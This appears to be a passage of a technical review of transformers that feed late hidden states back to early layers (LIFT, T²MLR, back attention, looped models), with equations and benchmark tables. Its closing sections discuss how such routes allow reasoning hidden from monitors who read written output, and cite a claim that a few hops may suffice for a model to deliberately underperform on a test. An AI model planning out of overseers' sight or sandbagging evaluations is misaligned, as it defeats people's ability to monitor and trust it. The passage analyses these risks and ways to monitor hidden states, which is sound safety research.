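*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) groups filler tokens with Coconut because both use extra positions. Of the two, only Coconut returns late information to the first layer, by feeding the last hidden state back as the next input in place of a word. Filler tokens, such as dots, are more useful as a control for written reasoning. If dots improved the answers as much as written steps do, the extra parallel computation would be enough to explain the gain from written reasoning.

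### Why feedback between positions slows down training

Feedback to the next position prevents a computer from processing all positions of a training text at once. If layer 1 at position 2 depends on the last state from position 1, the computer has to finish position 1 first, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 sequential passes. Learning also requires working backwards through all of those passes.

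Running the layers again at the same position avoids this drawback, because the second pass needs only the results of the first, which the computer can calculate for all positions at once. During generation, however, every repeated pass adds time, while feedback between positions adds little.

### Feeding back the model's predictions

Tirosh and colleagues' Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT) returns the most likely next tokens and their probabilities, in addition to the token it writes. If $o_i$ is the vector of logits at position $i$, the returned state is

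$$s_{i+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\mathrm{top}_k(o_i)/\tau\right)$$

where $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k = 1{,}024$ largest logits and $\tau = 1.5$ makes the probabilities more even. At the next position, the model averages the input vectors of these tokens, weighted by probability, and a small trained network $F$ combines the average with the vector of the written token:

$$\hat h_{i+1}^0 = h_{i+1}^0 + F\!\left(h_{i+1}^0,\; E^\top s_{i+1}\right)$$

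Here $E$ contains the input vectors of all tokens.

To keep training parallel, the researchers took states from a teacher, an ordinary language model that can process the whole text in advance. LIFT receives these states as inputs and learns to predict them, then switches to its own states for the last 10 percent of training. With the same amount of computing, an ordinary transformer could train on 42 to 44 percent more text. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

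| Parameters | LIFT | LIFT, feedback off | Transformer, same text | Transformer, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 30.65 | 32.44 | 32.43 | 31.04 |
| 350 million | 23.82 | 24.96 | 25.15 | 24.32 |
| 1 billion | 18.81 | 19.62 | 19.79 | 19.17 |

LIFT beat an ordinary transformer with the same budget. Turning off the feedback removed most or all of LIFT's advantage over a transformer trained on the same text but hardly changed the computation per token, so the content of the returned state matters. The state's width also matters. In the smallest model, a state with one token kept 13 percent of the gain over that transformer, 16 tokens kept 56 percent, and 128 kept 86 percent.

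Most of the success depends on the teacher. A version that used one extra pass to train on its own states only matched an ordinary transformer with the same budget.

LIFT can read a prompt one token at a time, so that a result can return to the first layer at every position. It can also read the whole prompt at once without feedback, then read it again with each position receiving the state that the previous position predicted in the first reading. With this second method, late information in the prompt can return only once. The two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on knowledge and reasoning tests at every model size, so a single return seems to provide nearly all the benefit on these tests. This comparison helps to separate earlier availability from longer computation, but it does not isolate the effect of earlier arrival, because the information still passes through the layers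 again after it returns, as in back-patching.

Long chains do help on tasks that need them. Two-layer transformers failed on series of twelve reshufflings, but a two-layer LIFT with a recurrent teacher solved 96 percent of series of length 32 after training only on lengths up to 16.

The effect on ordinary arithmetic was much smaller. With 1 billion parameters, LIFT solved 58.5 percent of sums of two single-digit numbers, compared with 48.5 percent for a transformer with the same budget. With three numbers, LIFT solved 8.7 percent and the transformer 9.0 percent. The paper cites the two-hop failures that back-patching repaired as a reason for feedback. However, its tests do not measure two-hop recall separately and include no harmful requests.

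### Feedback between middle layers

Cai and colleagues' model, T²MLR, returns a hidden state instead of predictions. It carries the state from a middle layer $b$ to an earlier layer $a$ at the next position. With $R_t$ for the state that position $t$ passes on, the update is

$$\tilde h_t^{a-1} = (1 + g_t)\odot h_t^{a-1} + g'_t \odot W R_{t-1}$$

$$R_t = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(h_t^{b} + R_{t-1}\right)$$

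where $\odot$ multiplies vectors component by component. The trained gates $g_t$ and $g'_t$ control how strongly the current and the returned state contribute.

To train in parallel, the researchers first process the text without feedback. They then pass each position's state to the next position and run the middle layers again for all positions at once, repeating this for 16 rounds. For texts of 2,048 tokens, this only approximates exact feedback, but it worked as well in short training runs. Training takes two to four times as long as for an ordinary transformer, and generation takes at most about 8 percent longer.

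Cai and colleagues compared several versions of a 30-layer model with about 135 million parameters. The table gives each version's average score on seven standard language tests. They trained every version on 10 billion tokens except the one in the last row.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 42.8 |
| Feedback from layer 18 to layer 13 | 44.1 |
| Feedback from layer 6 to layer 1 | 42.7 |
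| Feedback from layer 30 to layer 25 | 42.9 |
| Feedback from layer 30 to layer 1 | 43.4 |
| Filler tokens | 43.3 |
| All layers run twice | 43.0 |
| Middle layers run three times | 42.7 |
| Ordinary transformer, trained for as long as T²MLR | 45.3 |

The first three feedback versions each span six layers and need the same computation, yet only the middle one clearly improved the score, so extra computation alone cannot explain the difference. But the improvement is small, and each score comes from a single training run. The last row also shows that a developer with a fixed training budget would have done better training an ordinary transformer for longer. When Tirosh and colleagues trained T²MLR three times themselves, it also predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer with the same computing budget.

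T²MLR did better than an ordinary transformer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On the easy questions, accuracy rose from 24.4 to 28.3 percent in a model of about 360 million parameters and from 23.3 to 26.5 percent in one of about a billion. But the researchers had trained both models to write out their reasoning, so even the ordinary transformer could send the bridge entity back to its first layer by writing it as a word. The test therefore does not show whether feedback helps a model take a second step without writing out its reasoning.

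Cai and colleagues also added the feedback to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It solved 39.9 percent of the school math problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 35.8 percent for the same model trained on the same data without feedback. Developers may therefore be able to add feedback without training a model from scratch.

### A second pass that reads late states

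Yu and colleagues designed back attention to repair the two-hop failures that they had traced to a late bridge entity. The model first processes the prompt normally. An added attention module in a low layer then reads the upper-layer states of any position the low layer could normally attend to:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{low}}W_Q\,(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_{\text{high}}W_V W_O$$

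Here $h_{\text{low}}$ and $h_{\text{high}}$ are the low-layer and upper-layer states, the $W$ matrices are trained, and $d$ is the size of the vectors that attention compares. The model adds $B$ to the low-layer states and runs the layers above them again. Back attention therefore moves late information between positions and also uses a second pass. The first pass computes the upper-layer states for all positions at once, so training remains parallel, but processing a token takes about 1.8 times as much computation.

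This is the most direct test of a built-in route on two-hop questions. With the module in layer 6, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 3,484 questions from Biran and colleagues' collection rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent. Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 3.9 to 34.6 percent, and three other models improved by similar amounts.

However, the comparison was with the original models, which had no training on the task. The training could have taught the models what kind of answer to give. Training the ordinary model on the same questions would test this. The second pass could also have helped without access to late states, which could be tested by running a second pass with a module that reads only low-layer states.

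There is some evidence that the module works as intended. For "Mozart's mother's spouse", it learned to read layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", where the earlier analysis had found the bridge entity. On sums of three numbers, adding the module at layer 6 of an older Llama model raised accuracy from 67.1 to 93.2 percent, and the gain shrank steadily as the researchers added it at higher layers. This fits the idea that information has to return early, but adding the module lower down also makes the model rerun more layers.

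Yu and colleagues also trained very small models on addition. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 percent accuracy, the same model with back attention reached 93.8 percent, and a two-layer transformer reached 92.5 percent. Extra depth would explain the gain from back attention just as well as access to late information, because back attention runs the one-layer model twice, which gives it two steps like the two-layer transformer.

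### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two layers $P$ process the input $x$, a block $R$ of four layers runs $r$ times, and two final layers $C$ produce the prediction $p$:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

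The starting state $s_0$ is random, and the block receives the processed input $e$ in every pass. With 32 passes, the model has an effective depth of $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

In principle, looping addresses two kinds of lateness. If the meaning of "bank" settles in the third pass, the model can use it in every layer of the fourth when processing a later question. If a bridge entity forms in one pass, the model can use it to look up a fact in the next, because both passes use the same block and therefore the same stored facts, as in the small transformers with shared weights. But looping cannot change words that the model has already written.

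During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes around an average of about 32 and sent the learning signal back through only the last eight passes to limit memory use. More passes improved the trained model's scores on reasoning tests, up to a computing load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Scores on school mathematics kept improving over more passes than scores on a science test that requires less reasoning. These results show that the model can use additional passes, but not whether the gains come from earlier access to information or from more computation.

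Each repeated pass takes additional time. It also takes more memory because, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes, standard software stores attention data separately for every layer in every pass. Passes can share this memory. Cai and colleagues point out that sharing can also let an early pass at the current token use late-pass results from previous tokens, which adds a form of feedback between positions.

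The largest openly documented successor is probably ByteDance's Ouro, which *Truncate or Not?* (2026) says was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 training method that rewards the predictions from all passes instead of only the last. This raised the score of Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.6 to 86.0 percent. The limit on written reasoning was the same before and after, so the gain came from better training rather than longer answers.

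*Parcae* (2026) found that, for a model of fixed size, the best way to use more training compute was to increase the number of passes and the amount of text together. Adding passes after training produced smaller and smaller gains.

The survey also describes a comparison between two models, each trained on 250 billion tokens. One ran a block of 12 layers twice, and the other had 24 separate layers. The looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for the other, but it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 compared with 7.40. Both ran 24 layers per token, so more computation cannot explain the looped model's better mathematics score. It might have done better because the same stored operations were available in both halves of its computation. Having fewer weights might also have favoured general methods over memorisation, which is one of the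 benefits Geiping and colleagues hoped for.

Sharing weights leaves less room to store facts. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that all run 20 layers, and the version with eight passes has only about 31 percent of the ordinary model's parameters. A looped model may therefore be better at combining facts but store fewer of them. The comparisons here used mathematics and general text, so they do not measure this tradeoff on two-hop questions.

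### Earlier warnings and hidden reasoning

Feedback could help a model refuse sooner. Suppose a 32-layer model recognises a request as harmful at layer 28 while writing the fifth word of its reply. In an ordinary transformer, layers below 28 cannot use this information when the model writes the sixth word, and the layers that start a refusal may be among them. With feedback, those layers could use it, although the model would already have written the first five words. The papers on LIFT, T²MLR and back attention do not test whether feedback leads to earlier refusals.

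The benefit would depend on what information the model sends back to its early layers. LIFT sends back only the model's next-token predictions, so if the model represents a request as harmful but this does not affect those predictions, the early layers would not receive that information. The hidden state that T²MLR sends back could include it, but would still have to influence the parts of the model that produce refusals.

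The same routes allow more reasoning that does not appear in the text. Without feedback, LIFT's 16-layer model can compute through at most 16 layers before the result must pass through a written token. With feedback, that chain could reach 3,200 layers over 200 tokens. In the T²MLR version that feeds layer 18 back to layer 13, each token adds six layers, so the chain could reach about 1,200 layers over the same 200 tokens. Both models still write a token at every position, but those tokens need not reveal what the returned states contain.

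Geiping and colleagues see reasoning without words as an advantage. They argue that it seems wasteful to reduce compute-intensive internal reasoning to one token at a time. They hope hidden states can support thinking that is hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning, and let a model explore several directions at once. They think this can complement written reasoning.

The same ability is a risk for people who monitor what a model writes, because the model could plan something harmful in steps they cannot read. Safety experts have warned about the looped design that Kahn reported in OpenAI's Astra. Astra's depth may have grown only modestly, but even a modest increase could matter if Subramani is right that a model needs only about three hops to deliberately underperform on a test.

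Developers could monitor the returned states as well as the text. LIFT's states would be the easiest to inspect, because they consist of words and probabilities, but a list of 1,024 possible next words does not explain the model's reasoning. Shortening the list to 16 would make it easier to read but lose almost half of the improvement in perplexity. In T²MLR and looped models, the returned information is a vector, so a monitor would need probes or similar methods. Geiping and colleagues found that their model's states sometimes move in circles during numerical reasoning. Researchers can therefore detect some structure in hidden computation, but working out what a model is planning is much harder.
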